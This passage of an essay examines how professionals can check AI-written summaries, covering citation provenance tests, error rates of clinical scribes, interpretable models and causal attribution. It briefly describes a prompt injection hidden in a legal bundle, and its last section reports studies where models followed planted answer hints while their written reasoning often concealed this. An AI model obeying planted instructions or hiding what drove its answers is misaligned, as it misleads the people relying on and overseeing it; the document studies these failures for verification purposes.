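A second language model can then judge the matches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a tool that works in four steps:

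1. The software splits the summary and the source documents into sentences.
2. A language model breaks each summary sentence into single claims, keeping any hedging and any attribution to a speaker.
3. The software retrieves source sentences that score highly enough on either shared words or similar meaning.
4. A language model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence, and gives its reasons and the relevant phrases.

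One of their examples is a summary sentence about Hurricane Harvey. The source documents support its claim that the storm strengthened over unusually warm water, but contradict its claim that Harvey was a Category 5 storm when it reached land. They put it in Category 4. A single citation at the end of the sentence could easily have hidden this contradiction. But the model also generates the labels, and it can make mistakes both in separating the claims and in judging them, so a reader should treat a label as a guide to where to look.

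It is unclear whether AI systems find better sources when they cite while writing or when they add citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on several tasks. On one set of questions, the more advanced method of citing afterwards found 75 per cent of the expected citations, and its counterpart that cited while writing found 37 per cent. In a fact-checking task, citing while writing scored 94 per cent for correctness but found only 27 per cent of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored about 75 per cent on both measures. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding citations afterwards gave worse results when a model was already good at citing. Both studies relied mainly on small models far weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to which method a hospital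 or court should buy now.

### Testing whether a passage is sufficient

A cited passage may be relevant but leave out something the statement depends on. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) devised an automatic test for this in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They work with journalists who extract officers' names from police records on the use of force, which can run to dozens of pages each. The software asks a model a question about the full document, then asks the same model the same question with only the cited passage. If the two answers are the same or equivalent, the passage counts as verifiable provenance.

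The full document would always pass this test, so they also want the passage to be minimal, meaning that removing any one sentence would change the answer. Their software, BLIP, usually finds such a passage in two stages. It divides the document into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and adds them one at a time until the model reproduces the answer. It then tries removing sentences and puts back any that are necessary. Across five collections of documents, the final passages averaged between 3 and 11 per cent of the text. Finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

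The researchers also asked three models to pick out the sentences that supported an answer. They report that roughly half of the selections failed to reproduce the answer, but their own average failure rates are somewhat lower, at 26 per cent for GPT-4o, 35 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 47 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models and current ones may do better, but even a 26 per cent failure rate would be a serious problem for someone who relied on the citations.

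A passage that fails the test can still be useful to a person. Some of the eight people who tried BLIP found that it included a mention of Amazon that the model needed to interpret a sentence about employee numbers, but that they could do without. A passage can also pass without supporting the answer. For a question about the year a paper came out, one passage gave the right year but came from the paper's list of references and was about a different paper. Similarly, if the answer is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone may be enough to reproduce it. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran accept that only a person can finally determine whether a passage supports an answer. Their eight participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages from a search by meaning, but these ratings don't show whether the passages helped them catch mistakes.

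Minimality could also do harm in the asylum case. Suppose the software treats "14 March" as the answer to "When did the police arrest the applicant?" Statement 3 is enough to reproduce that answer, so BLIP would discard statement 5 as unnecessary. It would keep statement 5 only if the model's original answer had mentioned the doubt. A passage that contains just enough to reproduce an answer is likely to leave out any qualifications that the answer leaves out.

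### Two tools for checking

Xu and colleagues' tool, Summary Verification Space, displays the summary beside a canvas of source documents. When the reader selects a claim, the tool highlights the evidence for and against it. In one layout, the documents most relevant to the summary are on the left, and their vertical order follows the order of the summary's sentences. Another layout groups documents by topic, which can reveal a topic the summary barely covers.

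Eighteen people used both layouts and a plain list to complete ten tasks on collections of 60 news articles. They averaged 8.61 correct answers with either layout and 6.33 with the list. The layout that followed the summary also cut the average time from 12.25 minutes to 8.24. The plain list had the same claims, labels and highlighted evidence, so the experiment measured the benefit of arranging the documents, not of providing sources.

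Most of the improvement was in tasks such as identifying topics and finding relevant documents. The layouts made no significant difference to finding an unsupported claim, and there was only weak evidence that one of them helped people find a contradicted claim. Help with finding documents is still useful to an auditor with hundreds of contracts, who has to find the right one before checking anything in it.

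*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, which extracts data from scientific papers into tables rather than writing prose summaries. Its checker compares each entry with the paper, allowing for small differences in wording, and shows how closely they match. It also displays the three most relevant paragraphs with the matching words in bold, and researchers can ask a language model to find the passage an entry came from.

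Scientists used SCILIRE in four projects and changed between 7 and 35 per cent of the values in the first round of each. By the last trial round, that share had fallen in three projects and risen in one, and the time per paper had fallen in two and risen in two. These changes don't show how well the checker works, because SCILIRE had also started using the scientists' corrections as examples for the model. Nobody compared scientists with and without the checker. Some scientists preferred to read the supporting paragraphs, while others went back to the original paper.

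### Correct citations that the model did not use

A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this in an answer and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The citation is correct, because the document supports the statement, but unfaithful, because the document did not cause the model to write it. In their experiments, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful. Citations that software adds after the answer is written are unfaithful by design, since they played no part in the writing.

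Khan and Bhuyan tested how easily a citation can move to the wrong passage. In one case, a small model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and repeated the question. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of the model's cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Three models given further training that rewarded correct answers did no better overall.

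This result is less damaging to the view than it seems, because a reader who opened the cartoon summary would probably notice that it does not support the answer. The document about Berlin is a harder case, because it passes the check even though the model did not use it. People who hold the view reply that, for checking, it only matters whether the document supports the answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether someone can use it to verify the answer. They point out that people often reach an answer quickly and justify it later, and that the justification can still be sound.

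The reply is convincing for any statement that the reader checks, such as the date of arrest. Wallat and colleagues object that legal and medical documents can be too complex for a simple check of whether they support a statement. But the view doesn't apply in those cases, because it assumes that checking takes little effort. Proof that the model had used the passage wouldn't show that the model had understood it, either.

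The reply is weaker for statements that the reader does not check. A model that writes from general knowledge and then finds a matching passage will tend to be right about ordinary patients and wrong about unusual ones. A doctor who checked a few routine statements could become too confident about the rest. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. A correct citation looks the same whether or not the model relied on the record, so the doctor would need causal attribution or results from tests on unusual cases to find out whether it did.

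### What checking costs

Checking every citation could take as long as reading the source. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran measure the reader's effort as a share of the document. If a cited passage passes their test, the reader reads only that passage, which makes up a share *r* of the document. If it fails, they read the passage and then the whole document, or 1 + *r*. When a proportion *p* of passages pass, the average effort is:

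*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = *r* + 1 − *p*

Checking therefore saves effort whenever the passages' share of the document (*r*) is smaller than the proportion that pass (*p*). For example, if the passages make up 5 per cent of the document and 74 per cent of them pass, the reader's average effort is 31 per cent of that needed to read the whole document.

That calculation is for one answer, but a summary contains many statements. If a summary has *n* statements that each take *c* minutes to check, and the source takes *R* minutes to read, checking is quicker than reading as long as *nc* is less than *R*. Suppose a page takes two minutes to read and a statement takes two minutes to check. Reading a 400-page file would take 800 minutes, while checking a 40-statement summary of it would take 80. Reading a ten-page letter would take 20 minutes, but checking a 12-statement summary of it would take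 24. The asylum interview is an extreme case, because its summary cites five of the six statements, so a caseworker who followed every citation would read the whole interview except for the doubt.

How much time failed citations add depends on what the reader does next. The table gives the expected time for the 400-page file if each citation has the same independent chance of failing. In the second column, if any citation fails, the reader goes through the whole file after finishing the checks. In the third, each failure adds ten minutes of searching.

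| Citations that fail | Read the whole file after any failure | Search for ten minutes after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 1 per cent | 345 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 5 per cent | 777 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 26 per cent | 880 minutes | 184 minutes |

A reader who goes through the whole file after any failure saves time over reading it from the start only if the failure rate is below about 5.6 per cent. A reader who only searches for the missing support still saves a lot of time at 26 per cent, but a short search may not find it.

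The wording of the summary also affects how long it takes to check. Worledge and colleagues asked people to check answers from seven systems, ranging from ones that quoted their sources to ones that rewrote them freely. People took up to three times as long to verify the cited information when the rewriting was freer, though they also found those answers more useful. If a freely rewritten statement takes two minutes to check, a quotation might take 40 seconds, and the time needed to check the summary of the ten-page letter would fall from 24 minutes to 8. A supplier could therefore make checking faster by quoting the words most likely to matter, such as dates, diagnoses and expressions of doubt.

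A professional could check only the statements that a decision depends on. Before refusing the claim, the caseworker could look up the date of arrest in a couple of minutes. They would find the date in statement 3, but whether they also noticed the doubt in statement 5 might depend on the display. A link that opened the full interview at statement 3 would show statement 5 two lines below, but a box containing only the cited sentence would hide it. The caseworker would also need some other reason to believe the statements they hadn't checked.

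## The view that a tested error rate is enough

Evidence that the software rarely misreports an interview would give the caseworker a reason to believe the statements they hadn't checked. Some people think this evidence is all a professional needs. They argue that if competent testers have found that the software's error rate is low enough for the intended use, the professional doesn't have to know how it works or go back to the source each time.

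### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. For half a century, psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood, though its mechanism is still uncertain. These doctors had good evidence that the drugs helped, so few people think they acted irresponsibly.

Convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. A patient who asked for the reasoning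 behind either treatment would have heard a plausible explanation.

When causes are only partly understood, a measured result can be a better guide than an explanation of the mechanism. This seems to apply to language models, whose explanations of their outputs can differ from how those outputs were produced. Insisting on software that people can understand also has a drawback if that software makes more mistakes.

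A tested error rate only supports using a tool for the task on which it was tested. One model for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than average. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Using the model to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered them. Similarly, a low rate of factual errors in summaries of cardiology letters is little evidence that the software preserves an asylum applicant's doubts.

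### Reliability as a reason to believe an output

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this thinking into a theory they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine software that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the software is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

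They take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Each could be adapted to summaries:

- Verification and validation compare outputs with known solutions and experimental data. Testers of a summariser could have doctors mark its errors against the source.
- Robustness analysis looks at whether a result depends on an accident of the model. Testers could reorder an interview, or run the software several times, and see whether the same facts survive.
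- A history of successes and failures shows how similar systems have done in practice.
- Expert knowledge brings in the judgement of people who know the field.

An error rate comes mainly from validation, so even this theory asks for more than a number.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace a tested error rate. If a second program explains the first one's output, someone has to show that the second program is right, and it may be just as opaque. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* partially replies that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working understanding of a system and help a clinician justify a decision. That seems fair, but someone would still have to test whether the explanation helps.

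Durán and Jongsma themselves stress that being justified in believing an output does not settle what to do about it. Suppose software correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors could both act for safety and still disagree, one giving antibiotics at once and the other waiting for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of this but raise several problems. One is that people may trust a reliable system too much. Another is that a recommendation can contain a hidden value judgement, such as how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. With summaries, the error rate itself depends on a value judgement, since testers can't count omissions until they have decided what was worth including.

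Their other main objection is that reliability can lapse. They imagine a system that learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the system may keep overdiagnosing people there. Many algorithms change as they receive new information, unlike aspirin, which works the same way every year. A supplier can also replace the model inside a summariser overnight.

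In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that their list of evidence is open to additions, and they agree that physicians should not have to be programmers as well. But they say a physician should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, and should understand the input data and its quality. This is a modest demand for a blood test but a greater one for a summary, because the input data is the document that the professional hoped to avoid reading.

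### What auditors must understand about an expert's work

Auditors have rules for relying on work they couldn't do themselves. An auditor may need a property valuer or an actuary to test a figure in a company's accounts. International Standard on Auditing 620 requires the auditor to evaluate whether that expert is competent, capable and objective. The auditor must also understand the expert's field well enough to set the scope of the work and judge whether the result is adequate.

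To judge whether the work is adequate, the auditor asks whether its findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence. The auditor also has to consider whether any significant assumptions and methods behind the work are reasonable, and whether any significant source data is relevant, complete and accurate. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

This standard concerns human experts, but it is a useful model for software. The auditor doesn't have to be able to value the property, but can't accept the figure just because the valuer is usually right. For a software summary of a company's contracts, the same standard would probably require the auditor to know which contracts the software read, what it was instructed to extract, and whether the results fit the rest of the file.

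Under International Standard on Auditing 230, auditors must also keep records that allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what work the team did, what it found and what it concluded. A note that the summariser has a 2 per cent error rate would not be enough.

In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how these tools affected audit quality. Without that monitoring, a firm may have evidence that a tool worked when it was approved, but little evidence that it still works.

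### From an error rate to a single note

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences their doctors checked, a rate of 1.47 per cent. That sounds very low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has the same chance *p* of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

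The chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26 per cent. This covers every kind of hallucination. Only 82 of the 191 hallucinations were fabrications in the narrow sense, and the chance of at least one of those in the same note is about 12 per cent. The doctors classed 84 as major because they could affect the patient's care, and the chance of at least one major hallucination is also about 12 per cent.

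The omission rate of 3.45 per cent is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, so it cannot be applied to the 20 sentences of a note. The 1,712 omitted sentences come to 3.8 per note on average, and 286 of them were major. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44 per cent against 17), but there were far more omissions.

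*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in seven commercial scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Doctors rated 19 per cent of the hallucinations as highly relevant to care or worse, compared with 5 per cent of the omissions, but omissions still made up 60 per cent of the errors with that rating. A supplier that published only its hallucination rate would therefore leave out most of the serious errors.

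The 1.47 per cent is also an average over 18 experiments, most of which tried different instructions or ways of producing the note. One produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, and another produced three. A buyer would use a single version of the software, and its error rate could be far from the average. All the experiments with a language model used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company developing this kind of software.

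### What a small test can show

In their best experiment for omissions, Asgari and colleagues found no major ones in 25 notes, but the software may still make them. If it made a major omission in 11.3 per cent of notes, or about one in nine, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 25 notes (0.887²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore can't rule out a rate that high at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate of one in a hundred, the testers would need about 300 notes without a major omission.

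When testers do find errors, they can express the uncertainty in the error rate as a 95 per cent confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. If 5 notes out of 100 contain an error, the interval runs from about 2 to 11 per cent. If 50 out of 1,000 do, it runs from about 4 to 7 per cent. The measured rate is 5 per cent in both tests, but only the larger test would give a hospital that could tolerate 8 per cent good evidence that the true rate is low enough.

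A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of test notes, but not for differences between those notes and the reader's own. It also does not account for developers improving their instructions on the same consultations they used for testing, as Asgari and colleagues did. This second problem is common in milder forms. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested a system on independent data from elsewhere.

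### A census of three AI scribes

In August 2026 Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, reported a much larger test of products on the market. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. No real patients took part. The consultations were recordings of UK doctors with actors, simulated American appointments, and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves. They then counted errors in three steps:

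1. A language model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated their importance, and 5,898 went forward.
3. Two models from different companies read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any proposed error if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

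This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3 per cent of notes had at least one (confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6 per cent). One scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. Two scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations took place by telephone.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented the errors that were invented names or dates. Without those two groups of errors, the rate falls to 24.8 per cent.

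The findings also show that errors cluster. Different searches often found the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If these had been spread independently across notes, about 37 per cent of notes would have contained at least one. The actual figure was lower because some notes had several. The 26 per cent calculated above may be somewhat too high for the same reason. A doctor who finds one error in a note has reason to read the rest more carefully.

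Two clinicians checked samples of possible errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One of the researchers, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the samples also contained 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. Either the models were too strict or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The clinicians turned down only one of the 46 items, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

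### How the method of counting changes the rate

Fox and colleagues then compared different reviewers and instructions on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 proposed errors. The lenient instruction was to keep a proposed error, even a minor one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
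|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model alone | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model alone | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same each time, but changing the instruction moved the result from about a quarter of notes to nearly all of them. Fox and colleagues don't claim that any of these rates is the true one. They build evaluation tools commercially, so they benefit if buyers worry about measurement, but they have published their instructions and findings so that others can repeat the count.

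Strictness also affects some errors more than others. The strict panel upheld 32 per cent of proposed errors in doses and measured values, where a reviewer can compare two numbers. It upheld only 6 per cent of proposed omissions, and 4.5 per cent of proposed errors in which a note recorded a plan as done or a possibility as definite. For these, reviewers must judge what belonged in the note or how firmly it should have been worded. The lost doubt in the asylum interview is an error of this sort, so a strict test could easily miss it and produce a reassuringly low error rate.

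Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement between published figures. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives hallucination rates of 1.47 to 61.6 per cent for medical summaries. Omissions made up 84 per cent of the errors that Draper and colleagues counted and 23 per cent of those in the census. Fox and colleagues describe a supplier's research in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2 to 9.1 per cent once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported.

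NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for measuring it. A doctor would need to know what the testers counted as an error, how strict they were, which consultations they used and which version of the product they tested. The version may be hard to establish, since none of the three products in the census came with a version identifier.

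This weakens the comparison with aspirin. A doctor can rely on a drug trial partly because regulators and researchers have agreed in advance on what to measure and how. Until there is similar agreement for summaries, a professional can't use an error rate responsibly without understanding how the testers measured it.

### Whether an average is enough for one summary

Even a perfect rate would be an average, which can't show the caseworker whether this particular summary is wrong.

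Defenders can point out that doctors already rely on averages when they prescribe a drug that helps most patients without knowing whether it will help this one. An average error rate can also help a doctor decide which sentences to check. A sentence is worth checking if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the time the check takes, with harm measured as an equivalent loss of working time. If a sentence has a 0.65 per cent chance of containing a major hallucination, and a two-minute check would always catch it, the threshold is 2 ÷ 0.0065, or about 310 minutes. The doctor should therefore check any sentence where a major error would do more harm than losing about five hours of work, which would include most diagnoses and doses but not many other details.

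An average error rate is also the right kind of evidence for a hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe, if the hospital has a comparable figure for notes written by people. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write some notes and found that these had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The census had no human comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make records worse.

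Testers can try to make the average more relevant by measuring rates for particular kinds of case. Draper and colleagues found a median of five errors per summary for a consultation about a rash and none for one about headaches. They suggest that uncertainty may partly explain the difference, because the doctor was clear about the headaches but needed further tests for the rash. This is weak evidence, with only one consultation of each kind. If the pattern holds, though, an overall average would be most misleading in the doubtful cases where a professional most needs an accurate summary.

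Measuring error rates for more specific kinds of interview takes more data. A caseworker would want the rate for long interviews, conducted through an interpreter, with applicants who are unsure of dates, and few testers will have 300 such interviews. Software that estimates the risk of an omission in an individual summary could help, but its warnings would have error rates of their own.

A more basic problem with the drug comparison is that a doctor often can't find out in advance whether a drug will work for a patient, so the average is the best evidence available. The caseworker has the interview on file and could find statement 5 in a minute. A good error rate may justify not checking the interview when little depends on the summary, but it is a poor reason to skip that check before refusing someone asylum over a conflict between two dates that is explained in the same file.

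## The view that the professional needs to know how the summary was produced

On one view, a professional can scrutinise a summary properly only if they know how the software produced it. They would need to know what instructions it followed, which parts of the source influenced it most, and why it produced this wording. The view is appealing because the instruction to give the main events with their dates was a clue that the summary might leave out a doubt expressed in the source.

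### Why the process might matter

A judge who asks an assistant to summarise a witness statement can also ask why the assistant left something out. The answer helps the judge assess the rest of the summary, because someone who left out one of the witness's hesitations as unimportant has probably left out others.

Knowing how a tool produced one summary can help a professional scrutinise the next. A doctor who learns that a tool leaves out negative findings to save space can check for missing ones whenever they use it.

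People who hold this view disagree about how much of the process a professional must be able to see. Some would allow only software whose workings a person can follow in full, while others would settle for having the instructions published.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) sets out the strict form of this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers often try to explain one by building a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin thinks they should use a model that people can understand in the first place.

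The main objection is that the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the original model, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

An explanation can also match the outputs well and still give the wrong cause. Some American courts use software called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a model to explain COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

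In data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge can read three rules and see what they leave out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who does not know this cannot tell how far to adjust the score. Similarly, the caseworker compared the summary with a court document without knowing that the summary was likely to omit doubts.

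Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

Most of Rudin's examples are models that predict a single outcome from a table of facts. No short list of rules can write a fluent summary of an asylum interview, so the stronger proposal would probably not stop anyone from using a language model to write one. The weaker proposal is easier to adapt, because a supplier could report how many material facts its language model keeps, and how many a simpler tool keeps by copying out sentences or filling in fixed headings. A tool with the heading "doubts about dates" might well do better on the interview than a more fluent tool.

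### Publishing the instructions and settings

In its modest form, the view is that suppliers should disclose the instructions, any length limit, the model's name and version, and the documents the model processed. Suppliers could easily disclose many of these, but a professional often can't see them. The UK Home Office, for example, has not published the prompt for its tool that summarises asylum interviews.

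A summariser with secret instructions is a black box in both of Rudin's senses, and disclosing them would at least remove the secrecy. Rudin's main objection also doesn't apply to instructions, because they record what went into the model rather than reconstruct how it worked. They can therefore be incomplete as an explanation without being wrong.

Even knowing a summary's length limit can help a professional judge what it may have left out. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* compared summaries of clinical-trial abstracts at several lengths. Ten-word summaries usually kept the focus of the trial and the condition it treated, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Three physicians each rated the importance of the significant results 5 out of 5, while the models' choices of content,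 converted to the same scale, corresponded to a rating of 2.5. A doctor who knew that a tool had a 50-word limit would therefore have good reason to look up whether a result was significant.

It also matters which model wrote the summary. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries covered 81 per cent of the relevant content on average, and Llama 3.1's covered 71 per cent. Repeated runs of one model ranked topics consistently but differed in detail. Agreement on individual facts was only about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. A fact of middling importance could appear in one run and be missing from the next, even with the same instructions and settings.

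Suppliers might object that people could exploit published instructions, for instance by tailoring documents to them. Rudin's answer to this kind of objection is that a system people can easily game was probably badly designed. That answer seems too hasty for summaries, since a lawyer could phrase a weak point so that the software would probably drop it. But keeping the instructions secret also prevents the other side from noticing that the software drops such points.

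A doctor or judge can use a short instruction straight away. The caseworker could read "main events with their dates" in a few seconds and then ask for a second summary that lists every expression of doubt.

### Removing passages to see what changes

Causal attribution uses experiments to find out which passages influenced the wording. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method with three steps:

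1. The software splits the source into passages, usually sentences, and makes several shortened versions of it. Each passage has an even chance of being in each version.
2. For each version, it calculates how likely the model would be to write the statement in question.
3. It fits a formula that predicts this probability from the passages present.

For the six statements in the asylum interview, the formula would be:

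log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₆*v*₆

Here *p* is the probability that the model writes the chosen words. Each *v* is 1 if the software kept that statement from the interview and 0 if it removed it. The weight *w* shows how much keeping the statement raises or lowers the result, and *b* is the result with all six removed. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, so that the weights can be added up. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of the small ones to exactly zero.

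Suppose the caseworker wants to know why the model wrote "on 14 March" after "Police arrested the applicant". The following numbers are invented. The software finds that *b* is −5.0 and that the weights are 7.5 for statement 3, −0.4 for statement 5, 0.5 for statement 6 and zero for the others. With the whole interview present, the log-odds are:

−5.0 + 7.5 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.6

This corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^−2.6), or about 93 per cent. The table shows what the formula predicts if the software removes one statement.

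| Statement removed | Log-odds | Probability of "on 14 March" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 93% |
| 3 (the arrest) | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 5 (the doubt) | 3.0 | 95% |
| 6 (leaving in April) | 2.1 | 89% |

Statement 3 clearly led the model to write the date. The doubt in statement 5 made the model slightly less likely to give a firm date, but not enough to change the wording. A display of the most influential passages would therefore show statement 3, which the caseworker already had from the citation, and leave out statement 5. An engineer who already suspected the omission could apply the method to a sentence the model did not write, such as "The applicant was unsure of the date", and see how much statement 5 raised its probability.

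Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two fairly small models, using question-answering tasks and short summaries of news articles. With 32 shortened versions of each source, it matched or beat the other methods they tried. One of these used attention, the internal weights that control how much a model draws on each earlier word. It did almost as well as ContextCite for one model but poorly for the other.

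*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses a model's attention to cite sources for clinical summaries and to flag unsupported statements in them. It reports that how well the flagging works depends on whether the model has had further training on medical data. A hospital would therefore need to test the method on the model it uses.

Causal attribution is most useful when the model has misread something. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the more capable models it tested, and attributed 83 per cent to mistakes in processing the source and 17 per cent to outside information. If a summary turned nine days into nine weeks, a search for supporting passages might find nothing, while causal attribution should lead to statement 4. The caseworker could then see what the model had misread.

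The method could also help a judge whose bundle contains a hidden instruction, such as a line in tiny type telling any AI system to describe one party's evidence as consistent. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential passage more than 95 per cent of the time, though some of these tests used only about twenty documents.

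The method has several weaknesses that matter for professional files:

- A patient's record may repeat a diagnosis in many notes. Removing one copy changes little, so the formula can give every copy a low weight although the model relied on them together.
- Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next. Without statement 3, "They held me for nine days" follows the sentence about the opposition party, and the party appears to have detained the applicant.
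- A statement may follow from an earlier part of the summary. If the model writes that a patient was born in 1990 and then gives their age, the age may seem to have no source.
- If the model wrote a correct statement from what it learned in training, the passage that supports it gets a low weight.

Using 32 shortened versions also takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the summary, although the software can process them at the same time and reuse the results for every statement. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which a hospital may not have if it buys a finished product. A doctor could reasonably check any statement for which the method finds no influential passage, but following a citation is a quicker and more direct way to confirm a dose.

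### The reasoning a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When summarising the interview, a model might write that the applicant is unsure of the date but that three sentences leave no room to say so. A caseworker who read this would know to check the date. However, the written reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the answer.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they still mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

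Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always favoured a randomly chosen wrong answer. The five kinds of hint in the table led the models to switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another AI model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young left out the sixth kind, which only changed the order of the answers, because it added no text for the reasoning to mention.

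| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question marked this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

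Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and larger models were not consistently better.

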